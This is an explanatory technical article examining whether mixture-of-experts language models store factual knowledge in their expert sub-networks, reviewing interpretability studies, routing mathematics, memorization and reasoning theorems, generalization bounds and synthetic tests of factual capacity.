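# Do Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Store Facts in Their Experts, and Does Adding Experts Improve Recall?

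## What a mixture-of-experts model is and what it would mean for experts to store facts

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a neural network for predicting text that contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each piece of text. A dense model, the older design, runs all of its weights every time. The MoE design lets developers make a model much larger while keeping the computation per word roughly constant, and it has become standard for large models. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes a model that finished pretraining in November 2026. It has 535 billion parameters (weights) and uses 23 billion of them for each token (a word or a fragment of a word). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that uses 42 billion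 per token. *From Mixtral to Kimi K3* (Deng, 2026) reports that the number of experts per layer in open models has grown from a handful to nearly 900.

Most of the parameters are therefore inactive at any given moment, and the usual guess is that they serve as a memory for facts. This guess is almost as old as the large MoE model. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) argued that a network's parameter count limits how much information it can absorb, and they proposed experts as a way to add parameters with little extra computation. They held computation fixed, with four experts active for each input, and raised the number of available experts to 4,096. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, was 24% lower than for models that used similar computation but lacked the extra experts. That is a large gain, but a model can also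 get better at predicting news sentences by learning grammar, style and stock phrases, so the figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from knowing more facts.

### The layer and its experts

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward block. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into a token's vector. The feed-forward block then processes each vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that restores the original width. Both parts add their output to the vector they received, so the vector accumulates the outputs of successive layers. After the last layer, the model converts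 the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. A model recalls a fact when, for example, it assigns a high probability to "Dublin" after the text "The capital of Ireland is" without the help of a document or search tool.

An MoE model replaces some or all of the feed-forward blocks with sets of parallel ones. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, give the usual procedure. A small learned function, the router, multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a matrix with one column per expert, which yields one score $s_i$ for each of the $n$ experts. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores (top-$k$ routing) and ignores the rest. It turns the surviving scores into weights that add up to 1, runs the chosen experts on $x$, and adds their outputs together in those proportions:

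$$y=\sum_{i\in\mathcal{K}} g_i(x)\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(x),\qquad g_i(x)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal{K}}e^{s_j}},\qquad s=x^{\top}W_{\text{router}}$$

Here $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of chosen experts and $\mathrm{FFN}_i$ is the $i$-th feed-forward network. Suppose a layer has four experts, the scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and $k$ is 2. The layer runs the first two experts, with weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, and skips the other two. All of these models compute a weighted sum over a few chosen experts, but the details differ. For instance, Marin's router passes its scores through a different function and scales the weights to add up to 2.5.

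Developers do not assign subjects to experts. The router and the experts are trained together to predict text, and any division of labor among the experts results from that training. Without correction, the experts that the router favors early on learn faster and so receive more tokens, which tends to leave the others little used. Developers therefore add a load-balancing term to the training objective that penalizes uneven use. This term does not depend on what the tokens are about, so even use is not evidence that the experts have specialized by subject. Many models also have shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router's scores. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) included them to learn common knowledge that each routed expert would otherwise have to learn for itself.

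The router also chooses experts separately for every token at every layer. Marin has 48 layers and picks 8 of 384 routed experts in each, so a ten-token question leads to 480 selections of eight experts. To identify "the experts for Dublin", a researcher must first choose which token and which layers to look at.

### Counting the weights

A mixture-of-experts model can have far more total parameters than it uses for any one token. For example, in a layer of width 1,024, an expert with two matrices and a hidden size of 1,024 (the length of the intermediate vector between the matrices) has 2 × 1,024 × 1,024 weights, or about 2.1 million. With 64 such experts, the layer holds about 134 million expert weights. Under top-2 routing, each token uses two experts, or about 4.2 million weights. The sparsity, or share of experts left unused, is 1 − 2/64, about 97%.

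Doubling the number of experts to 128 raises the total to about 268 million, while the active expert weights stay at 4.2 million and only the router grows slightly. Widening the model instead enlarges every matrix, including the attention matrices, so each token takes more computation. Much of the research on recall and reasoning in effect compares these two ways of adding parameters.

Attention in a layer of this width has roughly 4.2 million weights, assuming the standard four square matrices, so the experts hold about 97% of the layer's weights. If facts are stored wherever there is capacity, the experts are the obvious place to look for them. But a weight count measures only capacity. The idea that feed-forward weights store facts developed separately, starting with dense models.

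### How feed-forward blocks came to look like memories

Feed-forward blocks make up about two-thirds of the parameters of a standard dense transformer, yet early research on the inner workings of these models concentrated on attention. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, turned to the neglected part and proposed a way to read it. Call the rows of the first matrix keys, $k_j$, and the rows of the second values, $v_j$. Leaving out constant terms, the block computes

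$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_j f(x\cdot k_j)\,v_j$$

where $f$ is the non-linear function. The input vector meets every key, the strength of each match becomes a coefficient, and the output is the sum of the values weighted by those coefficients. A block with a hidden size of 4,096 thus has 4,096 key-value pairs.

The algebra holds for any such block, so only experiments can show whether the pairs act as memories. Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 keys, found the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers responded mostly to surface features, such as a text ending in the word "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers responded more often to topics, such as television shows. The matching values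 in the upper layers also had some predictive power. The word that a value scored highest was the next word in its key's top example up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

The study found that these pairs associate types of context with the words likely to follow, which is very different from storing facts as separate entries in an encyclopedia. The layer's output combines hundreds of pairs. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the word the layer ranked highest was not ranked highest by any single pair in it.

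A few months later, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) moved from patterns to facts in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied BERT, a model that fills in blanks, using 27,738 facts such as "the capital of Ireland is Dublin". A neuron here is one hidden unit of a feed-forward block, which corresponds to one key-value pair. For each fact, they gradually raised a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value and added up the effect on the probability of the right answer. They kept the neurons whose large effects recurred across different wordings of the fact, about four per fact. Setting those neurons to zero cut the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only for high activation made almost no difference.

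The result is suggestive, but the number of neurons is small partly because the procedure adjusted its threshold until the average fell between two and five. A 29% cut also leaves most of the probability intact.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested which internal signals are enough to restore a correct answer after the input has been corrupted. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses three runs. In the clean run, GPT-2 XL, a dense model with 1.5 billion parameters, reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the researchers add noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually makes the model answer incorrectly. In the last run, they keep the noise but copy one internal signal from the clean run, then measure how much of the probability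 of "Seattle" returns.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a feed-forward block's output at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 6.6 points, with the peak in the middle layers, while restoring attention there recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward blocks recall properties of the subject and that attention later carries them to where the model makes its prediction. On this account, recall needs both parts, but only the feed-forward blocks store the facts.

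Two later papers weakened the conclusion. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that causal tracing does not indicate which feed-forward layer is best to edit to overwrite a fact, and that edits also succeed in layers where tracing does not place the fact. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the knowledge-neuron procedure to grammar. It picked out one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those", as neatly as it picks out neurons for capital cities. They also found that edited facts fail to carry over. For example, a model edited to give a new capital for Canada may not give a consistent answer when the question is reversed. They argue that feed-forward weights store patterns of word expression that do not amount to knowledge.

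For a study of recall, the practical part of that objection matters more than the philosophical part. A model that answers "Dublin" has the information in some form, whether or not that counts as knowledge. But if a method finds "locations" for grammar as easily as for facts, a location it finds is weak evidence of a fact store. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the key-value formula as a working description, and calls knowledge retrieval one interpretation of it.

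### From key-value pairs to experts

An expert is a feed-forward block, so the reading carries over to MoE models with one addition. If expert $i$ has keys $k_{ij}$ and values $v_{ij}$, the layer's output becomes

$$y=\sum_{i\in\mathcal{K}} g_i(x)\sum_j f(x\cdot k_{ij})\,v_{ij}$$

Lookup now has two stages. The router selects experts, and then the keys inside those experts match the input or fail to. The example layer above has 64 × 1,024 = 65,536 pairs, as many as the entire 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, and any one token has access to 2,048 of them. (Experts in many current models, Marin's included, have a third matrix, which changes how the coefficients arise but leaves the weighted sum of values in place.)

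*Memory for Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), treats experts as a form of memory. It describes each expert as a "persistent parameterized memory block" and the router as performing "context-dependent addressing" over the collection. The survey leaves the ordinary weights of attention and feed-forward blocks out of its scope, though it grants that they encode knowledge. Yet expert weights are learned in the same training and stay just as fixed afterwards. They differ because the architecture accesses them selectively, which doesn't establish what the router bases its selection on. The survey reports that experts tend to cluster around linguistic, reasoning or domain-specific functions, which would be a much coarser division than one by individual facts.

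This picture has also influenced how people build models. Damai Dai, the first author of the knowledge-neuron paper, also led the work on DeepSeekMoE, which was designed to fix two problems with earlier models. With only 8 or 16 experts, each expert has to cover unrelated kinds of knowledge, and different experts end up learning the same common material. The DeepSeekMoE team addressed the first problem by splitting every expert into smaller ones and activating proportionally more of them, which kept the total size and computation the same. Choosing 8 experts out of 64 instead of 2 out of 16, for example, raises the number of possible combinations from 120 to about 4.4 billion. They addressed the second problem by adding shared experts. DeepSeekMoE matched a conventional MoE model that had 1.5 times as many expert parameters. This result is consistent with the theory that inspired the design,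 but it would also be expected if smaller experts were simply more flexible functions.

### Three claims about experts and facts

"Experts store facts" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one often gets cited for another.

The weakest claim is the capacity claim, that adding experts raises the number of facts a model can recall. It concerns the model's answers and assumes nothing about its internal workings. To test it, researchers train several models on the same text for equally long, with the same width and the same number of active experts, and vary only the total number of experts. If the share of correct answers rises with the number of experts, that supports the claim. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) reported that recall rose with total parameters in controlled runs. If the share stays flat, that counts against the claim, provided the training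 text held more facts than the smallest model could absorb. A model may also answer more trivia questions because it understands them better, but tests with arbitrary material, such as random telephone numbers, largely avoid this problem.

The location claim holds that the weights storing the information needed for recall are in the experts, not in attention or in the embeddings, the table that supplies each token's first vector. Patching experiments like those Meng and colleagues ran are the natural test. If restoring the experts' outputs in a corrupted run brings "Dublin" back and restoring attention does not, that supports the claim. It is not conclusive, since an expert's output may pass on something that attention fetched earlier. If restoring attention works equally well, or if the answer survives heavy damage to the experts, that is evidence against the claim. Losing the answer when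 an expert is damaged does not by itself show that the expert stores the fact. The expert may be needed to recognize that "Ireland" is a country, or to produce a grammatical sentence at all, and removing it would then disrupt much else too. So a convincing experiment also has to show that unrelated facts and ordinary language remain intact, and that equal damage elsewhere does less harm.

Most people who describe experts as memory probably mean the addressing claim, that each fact is held in a small, stable set of experts to which the router sends the relevant tokens. This claim makes the most specific predictions. "The capital of Ireland is" and "Ireland's seat of government is the city of" should lead to the same few experts at the tokens that matter for recall. Deactivating those experts, so that the router cannot choose them, should stop the model from recalling Dublin as Ireland's capital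 without affecting its recall of Lisbon as Portugal's. The claim is weakened if rewording the question changes the experts but not the answer, or if no small set of experts is necessary for recalling the fact. Stable routing alone would not establish the claim, because a router that responds only to the word "capital" and always sends it to the same two experts would also look consistent across countries and wordings. Since a large model knows far more facts than it has experts, each expert would have to hold many facts, so the claim can only be about sets of experts, not a separate expert for each fact.

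The capacity claim can be true while the location and addressing claims are false. Added experts could take over recognizing phrases and names, which would free attention weights to store facts. Recall would then rise with every expert added, even though the facts were stored outside the experts. The location claim can also be true while the addressing claim is false, if each fact is split across many experts and layers and the router chooses experts by spelling and syntax. A model could even store all its facts in its experts and gain nothing from more of them, if the new experts only duplicated the old ones, a redundancy that DeepSeekMoE was designed to reduce. The only certain implication is that the addressing claim, as worded, includes the location claim, because it refers to experts that hold the fact.

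Researchers sometimes conflate these claims. Jelassi and Malach (2024), in their blog post *Mixture of Parrots*, report that MoE models memorized phone books as well as dense models with the same total number of parameters. They take this to suggest that the models route tokens "to the experts that contain the necessary information". The result supports the capacity claim, but their explanation is an addressing claim, and counting correctly recalled phone numbers cannot distinguish it from the alternatives.

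### The benchmarks

Five public tests come up repeatedly in this research. The sample items below are invented to match each format.

TriviaQA and Natural Questions measure recall. TriviaQA consists of quiz questions, such as "Which English king died at the Battle of Bosworth Field?" (Richard III). Natural Questions uses queries that people typed into a search engine, like "who wrote the music for west side story" (Leonard Bernstein). Both datasets come with documents that contain the answers, but in a "closed-book" test of recall, the model doesn't see these documents. It has to produce the answer itself and is unlikely to score well by guessing.

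GSM8K contains primary-school arithmetic word problems. For example, a baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, at 3 dollars each. How much money does she take in? Finding the answer, 54 dollars, requires three short steps in the right order and almost no world knowledge beyond the meaning of the words.

HellaSwag and WinoGrande are called commonsense benchmarks. HellaSwag describes the start of an everyday scene and offers four continuations. For example, a man who has just taken the front wheel off a bicycle is more likely to pull out the inner tube next than to ride away. WinoGrande gives a sentence with a gap and two candidates to fill it. In "Maria lent Joan an umbrella because ___ had left hers at home," the answer is Joan. Guessing scores 25% on HellaSwag and 50% on WinoGrande, so a gain of a few points on either does not mean the same as a gain of a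 few points on TriviaQA.

"Commonsense" is an awkward category for comparing memory with reasoning because it mixes the two. Knowing that a tire has an inner tube, and what people do with a wheel once it is off, is a kind of stored knowledge, and a model trained on many repair guides may choose the right continuation from familiarity. Working out who needed the umbrella takes some inference, but it also requires knowing what lending is for. The commonsense average that Jelassi and Malach use also includes school science questions, many of which ask for plain facts. Researchers disagree about how to classify these tasks. Jelassi and colleagues count HellaSwag as a reasoning task, while Nakamura and colleagues group it with TriviaQA as a memorization task.

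## What theory proves about memorizing and reasoning with many experts

Natural benchmarks mix memory with inference, but Jelassi and colleagues separated them with two artificial tasks. In the first, a model has to reproduce arbitrary labels for random inputs, which leaves nothing to infer. In the second, it has to find a connection in a graph given in the prompt, so having memorized other graphs does not help. They proved that adding experts is an efficient way to add memory for the first task, but that no number of experts makes up for insufficient width in the second.

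Both results concern a transformer with one attention layer followed by one feed-forward or MoE layer. The router picks a single expert, the model stores numbers with limited precision, and the output at the last token is the answer. The theorems establish whether suitable weights exist, but not whether training would find them. Let $K$ be the number of experts, $m$ the width and $n$ the number of examples.

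### Memorizing arbitrary labels

The memorization task consists of $n$ sequences of random vectors, each with a label of +1 or −1 that follows no pattern. Jelassi and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 0.99 over the random inputs, some MoE model gives the right label for every sequence with

$$\text{active parameters}\approx \frac{n}{K}+Km,\qquad \text{total parameters}\approx n+Km$$

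These counts leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

They proved this by constructing such a model. Attention averages the vectors of each sequence into a single vector of length $m$. The router chooses an expert using only the signs of the first $\log_2 K$ entries. With eight experts, for instance, three entries have eight possible sign patterns, and each pattern leads to a different expert. Every entry is equally likely to be positive or negative, so each expert receives about $n/K$ sequences. The shares vary by chance, but if $n$ is at least $K^2\ln(K/\delta)/2$, the probability that any expert receives more than twice its share is at most $\delta$.

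Each expert then memorizes its own sequences from the remaining entries. Daniely proved in 2020 that a two-layer network can do this with about as many weights as labels to fit, again up to logarithmic factors, so each expert needs about $n/K$ weights. The router adds $m$ weights for each of the $K$ experts, which gives the term $Km$.

Suppose there are $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ sequences, a width of $m = 100$ and $K = 100$ experts. Each expert memorizes about 10,000 sequences and needs about 10,000 weights, and the router needs another 10,000. Each input therefore uses about 20,000 weights, while the layer holds about 1,010,000. The number of weights used per input is lowest when $K$ is about $\sqrt{n/m}$, which is 100 here. With 10 experts, each would need 100,000 weights, and with 1,000 experts, the router alone would need 100,000.

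The omitted factors are large. The proof gives each expert a hidden size of $8n\log^4(m-\log K)/(mK)$. With natural logarithms, the factor of 8 and the $\log^4$ term together multiply the expert's size by about 3,400 in this example, so the proof guarantees success only with about 34 million weights per expert. By the same method, a dense block would need about 900 million. Much of the saving remains, but the theorem is a guide only to how requirements grow, not to how many weights a real model needs.

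In this construction, all three claims about experts and facts are true: adding experts adds capacity, the labels are stored in expert weights, and each example belongs to exactly one expert. But the address is an arbitrary pattern of signs. If the model received "The capital of Ireland is" and a reworded version of it as two unrelated random inputs, it would store them separately, probably in different experts. The proof shows that routing can divide up a memory, but it gives no reason to expect a trained router to keep all wordings of one fact together.

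### Why experts save computation and not storage

For dense models, Jelassi and colleagues proved a minimum by counting. A model with $W$ weights of $c$ bits each has at most $2^{cW}$ possible settings, so it can compute at most $2^{cW}$ different functions. There are $2^n$ ways to label $n$ inputs. To be able to produce every labeling, the model needs

$$2^{cW}\ge 2^n,\qquad\text{so}\qquad W\ge \frac{n}{c}$$

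Storing a million random labels, each one of two signs, takes at least 62,500 weights of 16 bits each. If each answer were one of 65,536 equally likely words, it would carry 16 bits, and the minimum would rise to a million weights. Real facts are partly predictable (a person with a French name is more likely to have been born in France), so they can take less space than random labels.

This argument doesn't depend on how the weights are arranged, so it applies to the total parameters of an MoE model as much as to those of a dense one. In their blog post, Jelassi and colleagues state the minimum for any model. The 20,000 active weights in the example could hold only 320,000 bits at 16 bits each, too few for a million arbitrary labels. The MoE model succeeds because different inputs use different sets of weights. A dense model's minimum storage also sets its minimum computation, while an MoE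 model needs the same minimum storage but can use less computation for each input.

### Finding a path through a graph

The reasoning task is to decide whether a graph contains a path of length two between two fixed vertices. An example is using a list of direct flights to decide whether a traveler can get from Dublin to Lisbon with exactly one stop. Suppose Alice knows which cities have flights from Dublin and Bob knows which have flights to Lisbon. A route exists if their lists share a city. Computer scientists call checking whether two lists share an item the set disjointness problem, and a theorem Yao published in 1979 implies that in the worst case Alice and Bob must exchange about as many bits as there are candidate cities.

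A one-layer transformer that solved the task would give Alice and Bob a way to do it. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) describes such a protocol round by round. Each of them holds the tokens for their own flights. Each attention head computes a weighted average over all the tokens, so the two first exchange the sums needed to scale the weights, one number per head. Alice then computes her part of the averages and sends it to Bob, who adds his own. Bob now has the attention layer's full output and can run the rest of the model alone.

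If the model has $H$ heads, each with an output of length $m$, and each number takes $p$ bits, Alice and Bob exchange about $mHp$ bits. That total must be at least about the number of vertices, $|V|$. The theorem lets $p$ grow with the logarithm of the input length $N$, so the result is

$$mH=\Omega\!\left(\frac{|V|}{\log N}\right)$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least proportional to".

Bob does everything after attention without any communication, so the size and design of the feed-forward part make no difference. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) uses the same argument for a different task, finding the most frequent item in a list, and explicitly allows a feed-forward part of any size. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) had already proved a similar bound for graph problems. Jelassi and colleagues extended that bound to MoE models by treating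 "choose an expert, then run it" as one large function that Bob computes. If a model is too narrow, neither a million experts nor a dense feed-forward block a million times larger would help, because the limit comes from how much information attention can deliver to the last token.

Tolerating occasional errors does not help much either. According to *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024), set disjointness still requires communication proportional to the size of the problem when the two parties can make random choices. For checking whether two lists are identical, however, randomness reduces the required communication to roughly the logarithm of their length.

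Dense models run into similar limits on other tasks. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) considers composing two functions, such as finding where Maria's mother was born from a list of mothers and a list of birthplaces. With $q$ entries in each list, one layer of width $m$ with $H$ attention heads and $p$-bit numbers fails if $H(m+1)p$ is less than $q\log q$. For lists of 1,000 entries and 16-bit numbers, the layer fails if $H(m+1)$ is below about 620.

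Jelassi and colleagues also proved that a dense model of width $|V|$ with one head can solve the path problem. Each city gets its own entry in the vector, and attention averages all the tokens equally. A city on one list then has the value $1/|V|$, and a city on both has $2/|V|$. The feed-forward block only has to check whether any entry exceeds $1/|V|$.

The comparison between dense and MoE models follows from the two results. A dense model of width $m_d$ has about $m_d^2$ parameters. If each expert's hidden size is proportional to the width, an MoE model of width $m_s$ has about $Km_s^2$. For the totals to be equal, the MoE model must be narrower:

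$$m_s=\frac{m_d}{\sqrt K}$$

If the dense width is $|V|$ and the number of heads is fixed, the MoE model falls below the minimum width once $\sqrt K$ exceeds $\log N$, or $K$ exceeds about $(\log N)^2$. For a graph with 1,000 vertices and an input of 2,048 tokens, $\log_2 N$ is 11, so the minimum width is about 91 and the threshold is 121 experts, ignoring constants. The MoE model would have a width of 125 with 64 experts, which is above the minimum, but only about 63 with 256 experts, which the bound rules out.

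A dense model of width 63 would fail too. Adding experts hurts in this comparison only because the model must be narrower to stay within the fixed parameter budget. An MoE model of width 1,000 could solve the problem just as the dense one does, although its additional experts would be wasted.

### More layers, written steps and smaller experts

A second layer removes this obstacle. In the first layer, the token for each city on Bob's list can check whether that city is also on Alice's list and record the result. In the second, the last token checks whether any earlier token recorded a match. The vectors then only need to hold a code that identifies a city, and the code's length grows with the logarithm of the number of cities. The communication argument also no longer applies, because after one layer every token's vector can combine information from both lists. Alice and Bob would have to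 exchange vectors for all the tokens, not just the last, which gives them more than enough bits to solve the problem.

The theorem covers only one-layer models, so it can't explain why a model with 20 layers would gain little in mathematics from more experts. Harder problems may require deeper models to have a minimum width, but this proof doesn't establish one. Jelassi and colleagues suggested that their results would remain meaningful at larger scales because of "the strong theoretical underpinning", though they said this wasn't guaranteed. For the reasoning half of their argument, their shortest-path experiments with deeper models are better evidence than the theorem.

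Writing out intermediate steps also loosens the limit. A model that generates text runs its layers again for each new token. In the protocol, each run lets Alice and Bob exchange another $mHp$ bits, so after $T$ tokens the requirement applies to $mHT$ instead of $mH$. A narrow model could go through the cities one at a time, look each one up in both lists and write down the result. This takes more computation but no more width. The theorem therefore restricts what a narrow one-layer model can answer immediately, but it restricts the model much less when it can write out intermediate steps first.

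The penalty of $\sqrt K$ also depends on how experts are built. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) approximates the total parameters of a model with $l$ layers, width $d$ and $n_{\text{exp}}$ experts per layer as

$$N_{\text{total}}\approx l\,d^2\left(4+\frac{3\,n_{\text{exp}}}{g}\right)$$

The 4 stands for attention and the 3 for an expert's three matrices. The granularity $g$ is the model's width divided by an expert's hidden size. The bracket equals 52 both with 16 experts and $g=1$ and with 64 experts and $g=4$, so a developer can quadruple the number of experts without narrowing the model, as long as each expert shrinks to a quarter of its size. But if $g$ stays at 4 and the number of experts rises from 64 to 128, the bracket grows to 100, and the width has to fall by about 28% to keep the same depth and total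 size.

The minimum-width theorem no longer rules out a model that keeps its vectors wide and shrinks only its experts, but such a model might still fail. The dense solution to the path problem checks $|V|$ entries separately, which takes about one hidden unit per vertex, and a small expert may not have that many. Jelassi and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle whether this design would work.

### Giving each kind of fact its own expert

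Facts come in sentences and in families such as capitals or birthplaces, so random labels model them poorly. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, describe each family as a task with a set of sentence templates and a table of pairs. One example combines the template "X is in Y" with the pairs Paris–France and Madrid–Spain. They proved that a one-layer MoE model with one expert per task can send each sentence to the right expert and predict valid next words with an error as small as desired.

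In this construction, one attention head produces a vector that depends only on the template and the position within it, and a second head produces a vector that depends only on the subject. The router uses only the template vector to choose an expert. Inside that expert, one group of neurons supplies the next word of the template, and another group maps the subject to its partner in the table. The expert needs at most about as many neurons as there are words in its templates plus pairs in its table. For five templates of ten words and 200 pairs, the limit is about 250 neurons.

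This works out the addressing claim for relations rather than individual facts. All the capitals would be in one expert, and deactivating it would remove Lisbon along with Dublin. Routing is also easy because the construction assigns each template to one expert. If a template served two tasks, the correct expert would be ambiguous. The opening words of a template can also be ambiguous. Another of the paper's templates is "X is spoken widely in Y", and after "X is", a router that doesn't use the subject cannot distinguish the two templates.

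The model's width must also be twice the number of templates multiplied by the maximum template length, so 250 ten-word templates require a width of 5,000. Nandakumar and colleagues proved a parallel result for dense models, in which each task has its own small group of neurons in a single feed-forward block. Facts can therefore be localized without a router, but a router lets the model skip the groups it does not need.

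Their experiments suggest that ordinary training does not produce this arrangement. They took 50 relations from a public knowledge base, with 200 pairs and five templates each, and trained one-layer MoE models on the resulting sentences. In the routing patterns they show, for 20 tasks and 7 experts, training on next-word prediction spread each task over several experts, with or without a load-balancing term. Clear task experts appeared only when they added a term that rewarded the router for sending each token to an expert assigned to its task in advance. Accuracy was similar under all three kinds of training, so a model can evidently recall these facts without keeping each relation in its own expert.

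### Active and total parameters in theories of learning

Memorization theorems describe what a model can store. Generalization bounds address how well a model predicts new examples after training on a sample. Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derives a bound in which the main terms depend on active parameters:

$$\text{error}\lesssim N_{\text{act}}^{-2\beta/d}+\frac{N_{\text{act}}}{n}+\frac{L\,\ell\,k\log(eK/k)}{n}$$

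Here $N_{\text{act}}$ is the number of active parameters, $n$ the number of training examples, $L$ the number of layers, $\ell$ the length of the input and $k$ the number of active experts. The data vary in $d$ effective dimensions, and $\beta$ measures how smooth the target function is. If $\beta$ is 1 and $d$ is 10, doubling the active parameters lowers the first term by about 13%. Adding experts while $k$ stays fixed changes only the last term, which rises slowly.

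The bound's assumptions make it a poor guide to factual recall, although at face value it suggests that additional experts are useless. It requires a smooth target, meaning that similar inputs have similar answers, but neighboring countries don't have similar capitals. It also assumes squared error, bounded weights and a router flexible enough to divide the input space as the proof requires. Even under these assumptions, a separate theorem in the same paper allows the approximation error to fall as the number of experts grows.

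The proof also has a gap. To count the functions an MoE model can compute, Mayaki divides the models into groups with fixed routing, in which all inputs use the same experts at a given layer and position, but real routers send different inputs to different experts. For example, a router could give each of 1,000 inputs its own expert, where every expert outputs a constant +1 or −1. Each input would use only one tiny expert, yet together the experts could produce $2^{1000}$ labelings. None of the groups with fixed routing contains this model, so the count leaves out the capacity that the extra experts provide.

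Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo (2026), in *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples*, avoid this problem by counting the ways in which a router can divide a sample among its experts. In their bound, the error from having limited data is proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to

$$\frac{K d_e+d_g}{n}$$

where $d_e$ is the number of parameters per expert and $d_g$ the number in the router, plus a routing cost that is no larger than the router's own term for the usual linear design. All $K$ experts count, because each of them is active for some inputs. For the layer of 64 experts described earlier, the relevant figure is 134 million expert weights and not the 4.2 million active ones.

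Ghosh and colleagues assume bounded experts whose outputs change gradually with their parameters, random noise in the answers, and a training procedure that finds the best fit. For linear experts, they also prove a matching lower bound, so no estimation method can avoid the dependence on $K$ in the worst case. This agrees with the counting argument for memory, since weights that can store a larger number of arbitrary labels also take more examples to determine.

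This drawback matters less for facts than for skills. A million unrelated facts have to appear in the training text anyway, and each expert can learn its share. A skill such as carrying a digit in addition is the same wherever it occurs, and if the router spreads the examples over many experts, each may have to learn the skill from a fraction of the data. This could be a reason, unrelated to width, why experts help less with reasoning, although none of these theorems establishes that it happens in language models. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the shared experts that DeepSeekMoE adopted as a remedy. In its framework, they leave the routed experts a simpler task.

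He and colleagues also show that experts can improve more than rote memory. They consider experts that each output a single constant, so that only the routing responds to the input. For a target function on a $d$-dimensional cube whose slope is at most $S$, the worst-case error is at most

$$\frac{S\sqrt d}{2\left\lfloor (K/k)^{1/d}\right\rfloor}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The error bound falls as experts are added even though the number of active ones stays the same, because the router can divide the input space into smaller regions. In two dimensions with one active expert, going from 4 experts to 100 makes the bound five times smaller. In ten dimensions, merely halving it from its starting value takes 1,024 experts.

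In Mayaki's own experiments, the loss on held-out text tended to rise with the routing term, as his bound predicts, when the model had at most eight times as many experts as it used per token. With larger pools, the loss fell again. With four active experts, going from 16 experts to 64 reduced the loss from 2.73 to 2.37. He attributes this improvement, which his theory does not cover, to specialization.

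## Synthetic tests of how many facts a model can hold

To see how much trained models can hold in practice, researchers invent facts, train models on them, and measure how much the models recall.

Invented facts make a cleaner test than trivia because a model can't infer them. For example, it can't work out the phone number 40718263 from the name "amber". Experimenters who draw facts at random also know how much information each one carries. An eight-digit number is one of 100 million possibilities, so storing it takes $\log_2 10^8$, or about 26.6 bits. A million such numbers carry about 26.6 million bits, so a model that stores 2 bits per parameter would need about 13 million parameters to hold them all.

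### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found the rate of 2 bits per parameter in *Physics of Language Models* by training models on short biographies of people who do not exist. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The employer determines the place of work, and everything else is random. The possible combinations (of 2 pronouns, 67,200 dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers) amount to 47.6 bits per person. The model also has to learn which of 160 million possible names are in use, which adds about 7 bits per person when there are a million people.

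Counting correct answers would miss partial knowledge, such as having narrowed a person's university down to two. Allen-Zhu and Li instead calculate the stored bits from the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct text. They add up the loss only over the words that state facts, because phrases like "was born in" carry no knowledge about the person. For $N$ people, $N_0$ possible names and $S_0$ possible sets of values, the estimate is

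$$\text{stored bits}\approx N\left(\log_2 N_0+\log_2 S_0-\frac{p_1+p_2}{\ln 2}\right)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the average losses per person on the name and on the values, and dividing by $\ln 2$ converts them to bits. A model that is certain of every value has $p_2=0$ and scores the full 47.6 bits. If it gives two universities equal odds but is certain of the rest, it scores 46.6, and if it gives every option equal odds, it scores 0. The estimate is a minimum. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, apart from small terms, a model with fewer bits in its weights could not predict randomly drawn biographies this well on average. The weights may hold more, including the sentence templates.

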